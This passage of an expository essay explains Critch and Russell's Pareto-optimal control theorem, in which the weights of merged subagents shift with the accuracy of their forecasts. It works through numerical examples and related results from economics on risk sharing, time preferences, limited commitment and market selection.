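P(B = 1 | h) = w₁P₁(o) / (w₁P₁(o) + w₂P₂(o)),

and likewise for B = 2. The probabilities of the robot's own past actions would appear in every term, so they cancel. The denominator is the same whatever the robot does next, so it can't affect the choice. The robot therefore picks the action that maximises

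w₁P₁(o) × E₁(a | h) + w₂P₂(o) × E₂(a | h).

This is the result that Critch and Russell call the Pareto-optimal control theorem. A subagent's weight after a history is its starting weight times the probability it gave to the observations, scaled so that the weights sum to 1. The rule is simpler in odds, meaning Alice's weight divided by Bob's:

current odds = starting odds × P₁(o) / P₂(o).

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. The probability of a series of observations is the product of the probabilities of each one given those before it, so the merged agent can update the odds after each observation. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot makes three observations. Alice had given them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, and Bob 0.25, 0.8 and 0.9. The odds go from 1 to 2, stay at 2, and then fall to 4/3, so Alice's weight moves from 0.5 to 0.67 and then to 0.57. The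 second observation has no effect because Alice and Bob gave it the same probability, and it doesn't matter how high that probability was.

Alice's beliefs change with the evidence just as they would if she owned the robot, and Bob's change as they would if he owned it. The weights change at the same time but separately, and the robot never combines the two sets of beliefs into a compromise forecast. It also plans for how the weights may change. What Alice expects from an action depends on how the robot will act later, including in cases where the evidence has favored Bob's beliefs over hers and the robot mostly serves Bob.

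The printed theorem is slightly too strong because it requires the best action after every history, including histories that the policy's own earlier actions rule out. A policy can prescribe anything after those histories and still be efficient. The same is true after observations that both subagents had thought impossible.

Harsanyi's weighted sum reappears when the subagents share their beliefs. The likelihood ratio is then always 1, so the odds never change, and both expectations use the same probabilities, so the robot maximises the expected value of w₁U₁ + w₂U₂. Constant weights require only that both subagents give the same probabilities to what the robot will observe. If Alice and Bob agree about the cake's colour but disagree about whether sugar will harm them in twenty years, long after the robot has stopped observing, the weights don't change. The robot still judges each person's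 share by that person's own beliefs about sugar.

With more than two subagents, B takes one value for each. Desai and colleagues note that the subagents can also be merged two at a time, in any order. Merging Alice and Bob gives another POMDP, which can then be mixed with Carol's.

### Applying the rule to the cake

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights. Alice gave red a probability of 90% and Bob gave it 10%, so a red cake moves the odds to 9 to 1 and Alice's weight to 0.9. Giving her the whole cake now scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3. After a green cake, the scores for giving it to Alice and to Bob swap. The rule therefore produces the colour policy, which no fixed weight could do.

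The fixed-weight robot's thresholds of 1/3 and 2/3 still hold, but they now apply to Alice's weight after the robot has seen the colour. Working backwards from these thresholds gives the best policy for every starting weight, not just equal ones.

| Alice's starting weight | Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/19 | To Bob | To Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 1/19 to 2/11 | Half each | To Bob | 18 | 29 |
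| 2/11 to 9/11 | To Alice | To Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 9/11 to 18/19 | To Alice | Half each | 29 | 18 |
| Above 18/19 | To Alice | To Alice | 30 | 0 |

The colour policy is best over a wide range of starting weights. Even if Alice bargained and got a starting weight of 0.8, a green cake would reduce it to 0.31 and the robot would give the cake to Bob.

If the disagreement is milder, the weights can move while the behaviour stays the same. Suppose Alice thinks a red cake is 60% likely and Bob thinks it is 40% likely. Starting from equal weights, a red cake moves Alice's weight to 0.6. Giving her the whole cake now scores 18, less than the 20 for an even split, so the robot cuts the cake in half whatever the colour, and nobody could detect the change in weights from its behaviour alone.

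The change in weights still matters because later observations add to it. Suppose the robot inspects the icing and then the sponge before it cuts. Alice gives each a 60% chance of being red, independently, while Bob gives each 40%. Two red observations each multiply the odds by 1.5, which raises them to 2.25 and Alice's weight to 0.69. This is above 2/3, so she gets the whole cake. Two green observations give it to Bob, and one of each leaves the weights equal and the cake split. Alice expects 0.36 × 30 + 0.48 × 20 = 20.4 from this policy, and so does Bob. Both do better than the 20 they would get from always splitting, although a bet on a single observation wouldn't have been worth making.

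### What the theorem takes for granted

Critch and Russell state some of their assumptions openly, and the model contains others.

- Alice and Bob have common knowledge of the policy and of each other's priors, which means that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. As with the cake, they must also have finished learning from each other, which Critch thinks unrealistic if Alice knows that Bob has seen things she hasn't. She might then accept a lower weight in return for his information, and the theorem has no place for such a trade.
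- The policy has full memory, so an action can depend on everything the robot has observed and done. A robot that forgot the colour before cutting the cake couldn't settle a bet on it.
- The robot can randomise once, at the outset, between whole policies, as the geometric argument requires.
- Nobody can change the policy after the robot starts. In the model the subagents choose a policy and then have no further moves, so commitment is complete. Critch and Russell mention the matter only in their conclusion, where they say that contracts of this kind could help negotiations provided that the parties stay willing to uphold them once the bets are settled.
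- The robot stands apart from the world it acts on. Critch calls this highly inappropriate for a machine that others might copy or simulate.

Like Harsanyi's theorem, this one doesn't determine the starting weights, and where the frontier is flat, the weights don't determine the outcome. At a starting weight of exactly 2/11 for Alice, the policy worth 18 to her and 29 to Bob ties with the colour policy, and so does every lottery between the two. If Alice could get 20 by walking away, she would reject some of these policies and accept others, even though they all tie at the same weights. Critch lists this as an unsolved problem for bargaining. He suggests altering the utility functions very slightly, so that the frontier curves and each weight gives a single point.

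### An older rule for sharing risk

Economists already had a one-step version of the rule. Wilson (1968), in *The theory of syndicates*, studied groups that make a joint decision under uncertainty and divide the payoff, and whose members may differ both in their probabilities and in their tolerance for risk. His starting point was a condition on efficient risk sharing that Karl Borch had derived in 1962. In every state of the world, an efficient division makes the following product equal for all members:

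starting weight × probability the member gave to that state × marginal utility of the member's share.

Marginal utility is the gain in utility from a little more money. If the product were larger for Alice than for Bob in some state, moving a little money from him to her in that state would raise the weighted sum of their expected utilities. The first two factors multiply to give the member's weight after the state becomes known, so this result is the control theorem applied to a single observation followed by a division of money.

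The weight is easiest to see when each member's utility is the logarithm of the money they receive, because their share of the payoff then equals their current weight. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981), in *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*, work through a case in which the state is a number s between 0 and 1. One member thinks all values are equally likely (probability density 1), and the other thinks high values are more likely (density 2s). With equal starting weights, the second member receives 2s/(1 + 2s) of the payoff, which is a third when s is 0.25 and about 64% when s is 0.9. If both had the same density, it would cancel and each would receive the same fraction in every state, because people who dislike risk and agree about the odds have no reason to bet against each other.

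Wilson wanted to know when such a group acts like one person. In the logarithmic example, when the two members compare joint ventures by total payoff, they make the same choices as one person with logarithmic utility and the average of their two densities. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because the imaginary person ranks only totals, and the sharing rule, which varies with the state, determines each member's share. If the second member's utility is a square root instead of a logarithm, no single utility function and set of probabilities reproduces the group's choices.

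Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, showed that a group with differing beliefs acts like one person if, in each state, every member's share is a linear function of the payoff. Wilson had concluded that linear sharing is also always necessary, but they showed that it is necessary only if every smaller group within the group also acts like one person. Their 1981 draft has a counterexample with three members, two with logarithmic utilities and one with a square-root utility. The three together act like one person, although the square-root member and one of the others could not do so as a pair. Anyone who wanted to join that pair would have to know both members' beliefs and tastes separately. The mixture with the variable B avoids this difficulty when subagents merge two at a time, since the merged pair keeps both outlooks instead of a summary.

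*A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (Wilson, 1967) is a precedent even for the sequential setting. It finds an efficient policy for a group that pays itself dividends over time, in a special case where the group again acts like one person, whose probabilities combine the members' own. Neither Critch and Russell nor Desai and colleagues cite this work. Their theorem covers more than the syndicate papers do, since it allows any actions and any outcomes, including outcomes that nobody can divide or pay for.

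### Experts who share a goal

The rule also applies when experts have the same utility function but different priors. *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement* (Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo, 2021) considers such experts choosing a medical treatment or a public policy. They can agree in advance on how the choice will depend on future data, and they settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their expected gains over the status quo. The group then acts like a single planner whose belief is a weighted average of the experts' beliefs. When the data arrive, the ratio of any two experts' weights is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they had given to those data.

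The rule is the same as in the control theorem, but here it changes only the experts' influence over beliefs, because they have no conflicting goals. The bargaining also sets the starting weights, which the control theorem does not do. Each expert's starting weight is inversely proportional to the gain they expect from the agreement, so more pessimistic experts start with more influence.

One of their examples illustrates the rule with numbers. Two theories are possible. Treatment 1 gains 2 if theory 1 is true and loses 5 if theory 2 is true, treatment 2 does the reverse, and the status quo is worth 0. Expert 1 is 80% sure of theory 1, and expert 2 is 80% sure of theory 2. A test points to the true theory 75% of the time. The setup is symmetric, so the weights start equal. Suppose the test points to theory 1.

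Expert 1 had given that result a probability of 65% and expert 2 had given it 35%, so those become their weights. Expert 1 now thinks theory 1 is 92% likely, and expert 2 thinks it is 43% likely. The weighted average is 75%, and at that probability treatment 1 is worth 0.25 more than the status quo. If the weights had stayed equal, the average would have been 68%, treatment 1 would have looked worse than the status quo, and the panel would have ignored the test.

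Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo also show what happens if the experts bargain only after the test. At 43%, expert 2 expects treatment 1 to lose 2 and refuses it, so the status quo stays whatever the result. Yet the advance agreement is worth 0.25 whichever theory is true. Without it, the panel would need a run of at least three results in favour of theory 1 before both experts accepted treatment 1. When the experts bargain after the test, each expert's influence depends on what that expert still stands to gain, not on how well they predicted the data. The rule therefore depends on the experts making an enforceable agreement before the test.

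Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo (2022) did not extend their account to experts with different goals. They write in an online appendix that a planner's belief can no longer describe the bargain in that case, and that they only suspect that their other results would still hold. The variable B fills part of this gap. If the imaginary planner's utility function depends on whose world is real, the rule for the weights holds whether or not the goals agree.

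### Two runs on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues tested the rule in FrozenLake, a simulated grid from the OpenAI Gym collection of test environments. A robot moves north, south, east or west and earns a reward when it reaches a goal. They changed the grid to have two kinds of goal, labelled 1 and 2. Subagent 1 wants the robot to reach a goal labelled 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Subagent 2 wants it to reach a goal labelled 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 0.2 probability of sliding the robot to a neighbouring square it hadn't chosen.

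The robot always sees where it is, so only B is hidden from it. Desai and colleagues computed a policy with point-based value iteration, an approximate method that finds good plans for a sample of possible beliefs and uses them for the beliefs in between. They sampled 331 beliefs.

In the first run, every move succeeded. The robot set off toward goal 2 in the top right corner. By the ninth frame it had made eight successful moves, and it turned downward and went to goal 1 instead. Subagent 1 had given each success a probability of 1 and subagent 2 had given it 0.8, so each success multiplied the odds in favour of subagent 1 by 1.25, and eight multiplied them by 1/0.8⁸, or about 6. That would raise subagent 1's weight from 0.5 to 0.86, or from 0.2 to 0.6. The first seven successes did not change where the robot was heading, although each changed the odds by the same factor as the eighth.

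In the second run, Desai and colleagues put the same policy on slippery ice, and the robot slipped on its first move. Subagent 1 had given a slip probability 0, so its weight fell to 0 at once and the robot went to goal 2. No later evidence could have restored the weight, since any number times 0 is 0. If subagent 1 had allowed a 1% chance of a slip, the same slip would have divided its odds by 20, and about fourteen successful moves would have restored them. Risk-sharing theory often excludes cases where one party gives an event probability 0 and another does not. According to *Bilateral risk sharing with heterogeneous beliefs and exposure constraints*, Wilson's approach relies on the parties agreeing about which events have probability zero.

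The two runs show that a standard solver can turn the theorem into a working agent that behaves as the proof predicts. They are weak evidence for anything more. The theorem was already proved, so the runs couldn't have refuted it. Each run had two subagents with beliefs that the experimenters wrote by hand, and one belief was exactly true, whereas real subagents are usually all somewhat wrong. Neither run compared the robot with one that kept its weights fixed, so they don't measure how much the subagents gain from the shift. The subagents also had no way to object, although Desai and colleagues did record the losing side's expectations, which fell once the robot's behaviour or weights shifted in the other side's favour.

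## Can the weights move when the subagents agree about the facts?

In the control theorem, the weights stop moving once the subagents agree about what the merged agent will observe. But the theorem also assumes that the subagents can't leave, that the merged agent knows exactly what each of them wants, and that every subagent's utility is counted from the day of the agreement, however much time has passed. Economists who changed these assumptions found that weights can move between subagents with identical beliefs.

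### Unequal patience

A discount factor is the number, between 0 and 1, by which a subagent multiplies a utility for each step it has to wait. Suppose a patient subagent has a factor of 0.99 and an impatient one 0.95, and they start with equal weights. The efficient plan maximises the weighted sum of their discounted utilities, so each subagent's effective weight at step t is its starting weight times its discount factor to the power t. The ratio of the patient subagent's effective weight to the impatient one's grows by about 4% at every step, reaching 1.5 after 10 steps, 7.9 after 50 and 62 after 100.

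The arithmetic is the same as in the control theorem, with discount factors in place of probabilities. The odds would move the same way if the world might end at any step, and one subagent gave it a 99% chance of surviving each step while the other gave it 95%. With different discount factors, though, neither subagent needs to be wrong about anything. Both can also work out on the first day how the weights will change, because no observation affects them.

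How much the impatient subagent loses depends on how quickly its utility flattens out. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, study a group that divides an income among its members at every date. Efficient division gives the impatient members more at first and less later. With logarithmic utility, shares again equal current weights, so in the example above the patient subagent gets 89% at step 50. If utility flattens faster (a relative risk aversion of 2, compared with 1 for logarithmic utility), the ratio of the shares is the square root of the ratio of the weights, and the patient subagent gets 74%.

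The group's discount rate is an average of the members' rates, weighted toward members who mind fluctuations in consumption less. Gollier and Zeckhauser prove that this rate falls over time under the usual assumption that people mind fluctuations less as they consume more. In one of their examples, two members have discount rates of 5% and 20% a year and hardly mind fluctuations at all. The group's rate starts near 20% and ends near 5%, with most of the drop around year nine. Gollier and Zeckhauser assume that everyone can commit to the whole plan at the start.

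A merged agent that kept its weights fixed at every date would abandon its own plans. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, working paper 2011, journal article 2015) describes a household of two people, Constantine and Patience, whose tastes are the same except for their discount factors, which are 0.5 and 0.8. With equal weights, a utility of 10 today scores 10 + 10 = 20, and 15 tomorrow scores 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both rewards are a day further off, the scores are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. But when the day comes, the scores are 20 and 19.5 again, and they take the 10.

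If the weights move, the problem is solved. After one day, Constantine's weight falls to 0.5/1.3, about 0.38, and Patience's rises to 0.62. Taking the 10 now scores 10 and waiting for the 15 scores 10.27, so they wait as planned.

Jackson and Yariv prove that if members' discount factors differ, any collective utility function that respects unanimous preferences must either copy one member's discounting or be time inconsistent. A compromise discount factor fails for much the same reason as the compromise belief for Alice and Bob. Suppose one member cares only about the first period (a factor of 0) and the other counts all periods equally (a factor of 1). Starting from a level stream of payments, each gains 1 if we add 1 to the first payment, take 6 from the second and add 6 to the third. A merged agent with the average factor, one half, values the change at 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5 and refuses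 it.

The theorem depends on Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency, which requires the group to rank future streams the same way at every date. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, call that property time invariance. They distinguish it from time consistency, which means that the plan that is best today is still best tomorrow. A weighted sum over members with different discount factors can have either property but not both. It is time invariant only if the weights stay constant, and time consistent only if each weight is the starting weight times the discount factor to the power t, rescaled. When a day passes, subagent i's future payoffs come one day closer, so the agent multiplies them by i's discount factor one fewer time. The ranking stays the same only if i's weight is multiplied by that factor instead.

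Millner and Heal also show that constant weights can describe the same choices. If each subagent's utility covers everything since the agreement, the weights never change. They shift only if each subagent's utility covers just what is still to come. In this sense, the subagents are still following a fixed agreement when their weights shift.

Millner and Heal use an example of twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, to show why the choice of accounting matters. A planner equally divides a fortune the twins inherit at sixty. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her half. A planner who kept equal weights on the twins' remaining lives would now give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Millner and Heal think most people would find this unfair to Bertha. They consider constant weights more plausible as a description of successive groups, such as generations of citizens who each decide how much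 of a nation's oil to extract.

The evidence from behaviour is mixed. In Jackson and Yariv's experiments (*Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, 2014), three quarters of the people who chose on behalf of a group favoured early rewards in the way Constantine and Patience did, and less than 2% were consistent. Millner and Heal object that these people made only one-off choices, so the experiments couldn't show anyone overturning an earlier plan. They also cite a 2014 study of household spending in which Adams and colleagues rejected constant weights with a common discount factor and found considerable support for weights that move with patience.

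Jackson and Yariv apply their theorem to motives within one person, as a possible explanation for inconsistent choices over time. Millner and Heal discuss only groups of people, but their result suggests that a walker who kept to every plan would have to give less and less weight to the less patient drives. If the climbing subagent were the more patient of the two, the walker would train for a summit months away, and comfort would count for less each week. Someone who resolves every night to get up early and stays in bed every morning looks more like a merged agent that resets its weights each day. This is an inference, and other theories of self-control also explain staying in bed.

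### Subagents that can walk away

If subagents can leave the merger, an agreement lasts only if it always offers each of them at least as much as leaving would. Economists call this limited commitment and have studied it in villages where households help each other through bad harvests without written contracts.

*Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1993) gives an example in which two people receive one unit of food a day between them. Each day, either person is equally likely to get all of it, and both know this. Utility is the square root of the amount eaten, and both have a discount factor of 0.5. Always splitting the food equally is worth 1.41 to each. But whoever receives the food today could eat it all, which is worth 1, and then live without help, which is worth another 0.5. The total of 1.5 is more than 1.41, so the equal split doesn't hold.

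The best agreement that both people will keep gives 64% of the food to whoever received it. That person gets √0.64 = 0.8 today and expects another 0.7 in the future, for a total of 1.5, which is exactly what they would get by leaving. An agent that maximises a weighted sum would divide the food this way if the recipient's weight were 4/7 and the other person's 3/7. The two people swap weights whenever the food goes to the other person instead.

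Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, prove the general rule. Each state of the world has its own range of efficient weights. The current weights don't change if they lie within the range for today's state. Otherwise they move to the nearest end of that range, where the party that was tempted to leave is just willing to stay, and remain there until a state arises whose range excludes them.

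*Recursive contracts* (Marcet and Marimon, 2019) gives a general method for problems of this kind. The method keeps a running record of the constraints that have been binding and uses that record as weights on the parties' future utilities. The proof of the control theorem starts from Bellman's step-by-step property, which fails here because earlier promises limit what the agent may do now.

Whether the weights settle depends on how patient the parties are. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, shows that sufficiently patient parties eventually share risk fully, while less patient ones never do. In the food example, the discount factor that separates the two cases is about 0.59. At 0.9, any constant split that gives each person at least 30% of the food can last. If one of them negotiates a starting weight of 0.9, that person gets 99% of the food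 until the first day the other person receives it. The weight then drops to 0.6 and the share to 70%, and neither changes again. At a discount factor of 0.5, the weights never settle, and the starting weights no longer affect the split once each person has received the food at least once.

Ligon and colleagues tested their rule on consumption data from three Indian villages. It predicted household consumption better than a full-insurance model did, and better than a version in which the weights return to their starting values whenever possible. The second result suggests that past crises have a lasting effect on the weights. The rule was less successful at explaining differences between households, since the wealthier ones consumed less than it predicted. Direct penalties for leaving, such as a reprimand from the village council, make the weights steadier. If the penalties are large enough,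 any starting weights can last.

None of these economists writes about drives, so applying the rule to one mind is an inference. Hunger can't leave the body, but it might take control of behaviour when it is strong enough. A compromise among drives could then survive only by giving hunger more weight at such moments. Under the rule, hunger would keep that extra weight once food was plentiful again, until another drive came close to taking over.

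### Needs that only one subagent can see

In the village models, everyone knows who had the bad harvest. Suppose instead that each subagent's need varies from day to day and only that subagent knows how great it is. If the merged agent simply gave more to whoever claimed the greater need, every subagent would claim great need every day. (Misreporting beliefs is a separate problem.) Honesty is in a subagent's interest only if claiming great need has a drawback, so the efficient plan gives a subagent that asks for more today a smaller weight later, and one that reports little need a larger weight. The weights then move even though every subagent is honest and they all hold the same beliefs about how needs vary.

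These movements don't cancel out. Suppose a large group shares a fixed supply, and each member's need is equally likely to be great or small on any day. Suppose also, for illustration, that great need multiplies a member's weight by 0.75 and small need multiplies it by 1.25. One day of each kind multiplies the weight by 0.94, so after 50 days of each, a member has about 4% of the weight they started with. The average weight across the group stays the same only because a few lucky members have very large weights. No weight can settle well above zero, because each new report has to change it.

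According to Kocherlakota's summary, Thomas and Worrall (1990) and Atkeson and Lucas (1992) found that under efficient arrangements of this kind, each person's utility falls to its lowest possible value with probability one. People can still willingly accept such an arrangement at the start, because the insurance helps them now and they discount the distant loss.

The result doesn't hold in every model. Kocherlakota notes an exception in Wang (1992), where people also have private information but the allocation keeps fluctuating in a stable pattern. A right to leave can also prevent the collapse, because nobody's prospects can fall below what they could get on their own. When two partners repeatedly make joint decisions and both have outside options, their prospects keep varying across the whole feasible range and never get stuck at either end.

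A merged agent that is more patient than its subagents also has a reason to restore low weights. Using a discount factor of 0.99 when a subagent uses 0.95 is mathematically the same as counting that subagent's welfare as seen from the first day, plus a little more for its welfare as seen from each later day. These additions raise the subagent's weight at every step, however low past reports have pushed it.

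Applying this to drives in one agent is again an inference, and the doubtful premise is that each drive has private information. Kocherlakota observes that it is hard to falsely claim to be poor within a family, and drives in one body probably have even less private information. The comfort subagent could hardly exaggerate the walker's tiredness for long if the rest of the brain could sense how tired the muscles were. If it could exaggerate, each day of rest under an efficient plan would reduce its influence over later days, and one of the two drives might eventually control the walker alone. An animal whose hunger had lost all influence would starve, so natural selection would probably keep the weight of any drive the body needs above some minimum.

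## Does the better forecaster end up with all the weight?

The weights change after every observation to which the subagents had given different probabilities, and an agent that acts for years makes thousands of observations. If two subagents keep making different forecasts and never revise them, the weight of the one further from the truth shrinks towards zero. If both learn from what the agent sees, both weights can settle above zero.

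### The average speed

Under Critch and Russell's rule, each observation multiplies the odds between two subagents by a likelihood ratio. Logarithms turn this product into a sum:

log odds now = log starting odds + sum of log(p₁/p₂) over all observations,

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two subagents gave to an observation just before it came in.

Suppose the merged agent records each day whether it rains. Rain falls on 70% of days, and each day is independent of the others. Subagent 1 always forecasts 70% and subagent 2 always forecasts 50%. A rainy day adds log(0.7/0.5) = 0.336 to subagent 1's log odds, and a dry day adds log(0.3/0.5) = −0.511. The average gain per day is 0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511 = 0.082.

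The general formula uses relative entropy, which measures how far a forecast p lies from the true probabilities q. It is the sum over outcomes of q × log(q/p), which is zero if the forecast is exactly right and positive otherwise. The average gain in log odds is the sum of q × log(p₁/p₂). Since log(p₁/p₂) = log(q/p₂) − log(q/p₁), this equals

relative entropy of forecast 2 − relative entropy of forecast 1.

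In the example, forecast 1 is exactly right, so its relative entropy is 0 and the whole gain comes from forecast 2's error. If the subagents start with equal weights, the log odds in favor of subagent 1 average 1.65 after 20 days, which corresponds to odds of about 5 to 1 and a weight of 0.84. After 50 days they average 4.11, which corresponds to odds of about 61 to 1 and a weight of 0.98.

Luck can delay this. Subagent 2 still has a 23% chance of having more weight than subagent 1 after 20 days, and an 8% chance after 50 days. The table shows how the typical pace depends on the rival's forecast when subagent 1 is exactly right.

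| Rival's forecast | Average gain per day | Subagent 1's weight, day 20 | Day 50 | Day 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.082 | 0.84 | 0.98 | above 0.999 |
| 60% | 0.022 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 65% | 0.006 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 80% | 0.028 | 0.64 | 0.80 | above 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.154 | 0.96 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

For small errors, the speed at which weight shifts grows roughly with the square of the error. Against a rival who forecasts 69%, subagent 1 would need about 7,000 days to reach a weight of 0.84. Forecasters who err towards certainty also lose weight faster. Forecasts of 60% and 80% are both ten points off, but the second gives dry days only a 20% chance. If those two forecasters were the only subagents, the log of their weight ratio would move about 0.007 a day in favour of the one who says 60%, who would reach 0.84 after about 250 days. That forecaster would eventually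 hold nearly all the weight while still being ten points off.

### Why each subagent expects to gain

Subagent 2 believes rain falls on half of all days, so it expects the log odds to move towards itself by 0.087 a day. From equal weights, a rainy day moves subagent 1's weight to 0.583 and a dry day moves it to 0.375. Subagent 1, which thinks rain is 70% likely, and subagent 2, which thinks it is 50% likely, each expect to hold a weight of 0.521 tomorrow. The two expectations add up to more than 1, so at least one of them is mistaken.

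A third answer comes from the imaginary mixture in the proof of the control theorem, where each subagent's weight is the probability that its world is the real one. At equal weights, the mixture's probability of rain is 60%, so the expected weight of subagent 1 is 0.6 × 0.583 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.5, the same as today. This holds for any forecasts, because anyone who expected a probability to rise tomorrow should already have raised it. Under the mixture, the weight is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value.

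This also explains why each subagent expects its own weight to rise, unless the observation can't move the weights. Subagent 1's probability for an observation is the mixture's probability multiplied by the ratio of subagent 1's new weight to its old one. Subagent 1 therefore assigns more probability than the mixture does to observations that would raise its weight, and less to those that would lower it.

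### When the weights settle

Joseph Doob proved that a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges with probability one. The mixture therefore assigns probability one to the weights converging. They can settle at 0 and 1 or anywhere in between, depending on how far each subagent allowed for the other being right.

Suppose subagent 2 isn't certain of 50%. It gives a 1% chance to rain on 70% of days, as subagent 1 believes, and a 99% chance to rain on 50%. Whatever the weather, subagent 2 then gives the record at least 1% of the probability that subagent 1 gives it. If they start with equal weights, the odds against subagent 2 never get worse than 100 to 1, and its share falls towards about 1% of the total as the evidence rules out the 50% hypothesis. If it had initially given subagent 1's view a 20% chance, it would have kept about 17%. A subagent that is certain of 50% has no such minimum,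 and its weight typically falls below 1% after 56 days and keeps shrinking.

In practice, few subagents would begin with only two hypotheses. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture in an online course on quantitative economics, covers a case with a continuous range of hypotheses. Two people watch the same coin and don't know how often it lands heads. The sceptic's prior for that frequency has an average of 11%, and the optimist's is its mirror image, with an average of 89%. Both update on every toss.

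If the weights start equal, a first toss of heads leaves the sceptic with 1/9 of the weight. Later tosses matter less and less, because the two people's forecasts converge. The likelihood ratio settles at the ratio of the two prior densities at the coin's true frequency p, which here is ((1 − p)/p)⁷. For a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, the odds settle at 76 to 1 against the sceptic, who keeps 1.3% of the weight. At 55% the sceptic would keep about 20%, and at 50% the weights would return to where they started. In the lecture's simulation, the log likelihood ratio had reached −4.07 after 600 tosses, close to its limit of −4.33.

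David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the general theorem about such convergence in 1962. If subagent 2 gives positive probability to every event that subagent 1 considers possible, including events that concern the whole infinite future, then subagent 1 is certain that their forecasts of everything still to come will merge and that the likelihood ratio will settle at a finite value above zero. If subagent 1 also gives positive probability to every event that subagent 2 considers possible, both are certain of this.

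The condition about the infinite future is hard to meet. A subagent certain that the chance of rain is 70% and another certain that it is 50% both give some probability to every finite run of weather. They still violate the condition, because the first is sure that the long-run frequency of rain will be 70% and the second gives that no chance. As QuantEcon points out, the theorem also doesn't strictly cover a coin with a fixed 65% chance of heads, because a person who spreads belief smoothly over all frequencies gives exactly 65% a probability of zero. The lecture uses a different theorem to show that the forecasts merge in that case, and the formula for the ratio still holds.

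The weights also stop changing when the merged agent no longer makes observations on which the subagents disagree. Suppose the walker's climbing subagent thinks that storms hit the ridge on 20% of days and the comfort subagent thinks 60%. Each stormy day on the ridge triples the odds in comfort's favor. After two storms in a row, comfort's weight has gone from 0.5 to 0.9, and the walker may decide to keep to the forest, where it can't see the ridge's weather. If so, the weights stay at 0.9 and 0.1 for the rest of the walker's life, even if the climbing subagent was right and the two storms were a 1-in-25 run of bad luck. An efficient policy takes account of what another trip would reveal, but it can still keep the walker in the forest if the trip's expected drawbacks outweigh the value of the information.

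### Traders who vanish

Economists have studied the same question about markets, where each trader's weight is their wealth. Since the 1950s, some have argued that bad forecasters lose money to good ones until only the good ones affect prices. This is called the market selection hypothesis.

A market of separate traders can behave like a merged agent. If the market is complete, meaning that traders can bet on every possible event, its outcome is Pareto optimal under standard assumptions. The outcome therefore maximises a weighted sum of the traders' expected utilities, each calculated with that trader's own beliefs. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) describes the market as "a Bayesian learner" in an example where all traders are equally patient and have logarithmic utility. In this example, each trader's share of the wealth changes exactly as a subagent's weight does, and the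 price of a bet that pays 1 is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth.

Accuracy doesn't guarantee success in every market model. In 1992 Blume and Easley showed that among traders who all save the same fraction of their wealth, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their returns end up with everything. If nobody does that, the winners need not be the best forecasters. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) lets traders choose how much to save, and finds that among those with the same discount factor, the ones who predict accurately prosper most and drive out the rest.

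Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to every Pareto-optimal allocation, whether or not a market produces it. Only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives. Their survey of the field, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), gives a simple version of the theorem, with these conditions:

- Traders live for ever, and each maximises the expected discounted sum of the utility of their own consumption.
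- Each trader gains less from every further unit, and the gain from the first crumb is unlimited.
- The total supply always stays between two fixed positive amounts.
- No trader gives probability zero to anything that can happen.
- The state of the world on each date is an independent draw from the same distribution, and every trader believes this, though they may be wrong about the distribution.

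A trader's survival index is then

log(discount factor) − relative entropy of the trader's forecast.

Any trader whose index is lower than another trader's vanishes, meaning their consumption falls to zero in the long run with probability one.

The proof uses Borch's condition that current weight times marginal utility is the same for everyone, where the weight also includes the discount factor to the power t. Take the ratio of the lower-index trader's marginal utility to the higher-index trader's. By the law of large numbers, its logarithm grows on average each period by the difference between their indices. The higher-index trader's marginal utility can't fall to zero, because nobody can consume more than the total supply. The other trader's marginal utility must therefore grow without limit, which happens only if their consumption goes to zero.

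Patience can make up for bad forecasting. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening each day. One trader forecasts 70% and has a discount factor of 0.95, while a rival forecasts 60% and has a discount factor of 0.99. In log weight relative to the accurate trader, the rival loses an average of 0.022 a day through inaccuracy but gains 0.041 through patience, so the accurate trader's weight shrinks toward zero. A rival who forecasts 50% loses 0.082 a day, which is more than patience gains, so the rival's weight shrinks toward zero instead. The two effects balance at a forecast of about 56%.

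Traders who learn the truth can still vanish if they learn it more slowly. Blume and Easley compare Bayesian traders who all allow for the truth but have different numbers of unknown quantities to estimate. Suppose each day is rainy, foggy or sunny. One trader assumes that fog and sun are equally likely and estimates only the chance of rain, while the other estimates the chances of rain and fog separately. If fog and sun really are equally likely, both learn the right probabilities, but the second makes worse forecasts along the way. Each extra unknown moves the odds against a trader by a factor of about the square root of the number of observations. For the second trader, that is roughly 10 after 100 days and 100 after 10,000, give or take a random factor that doesn't keep growing.

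This doesn't contradict the earlier floor on the weights, because the trader with two unknowns gave no probability to fog and sun being exactly equal. A trader who had put 5% of their prior on that simpler view would never have lost more than a factor of 20.

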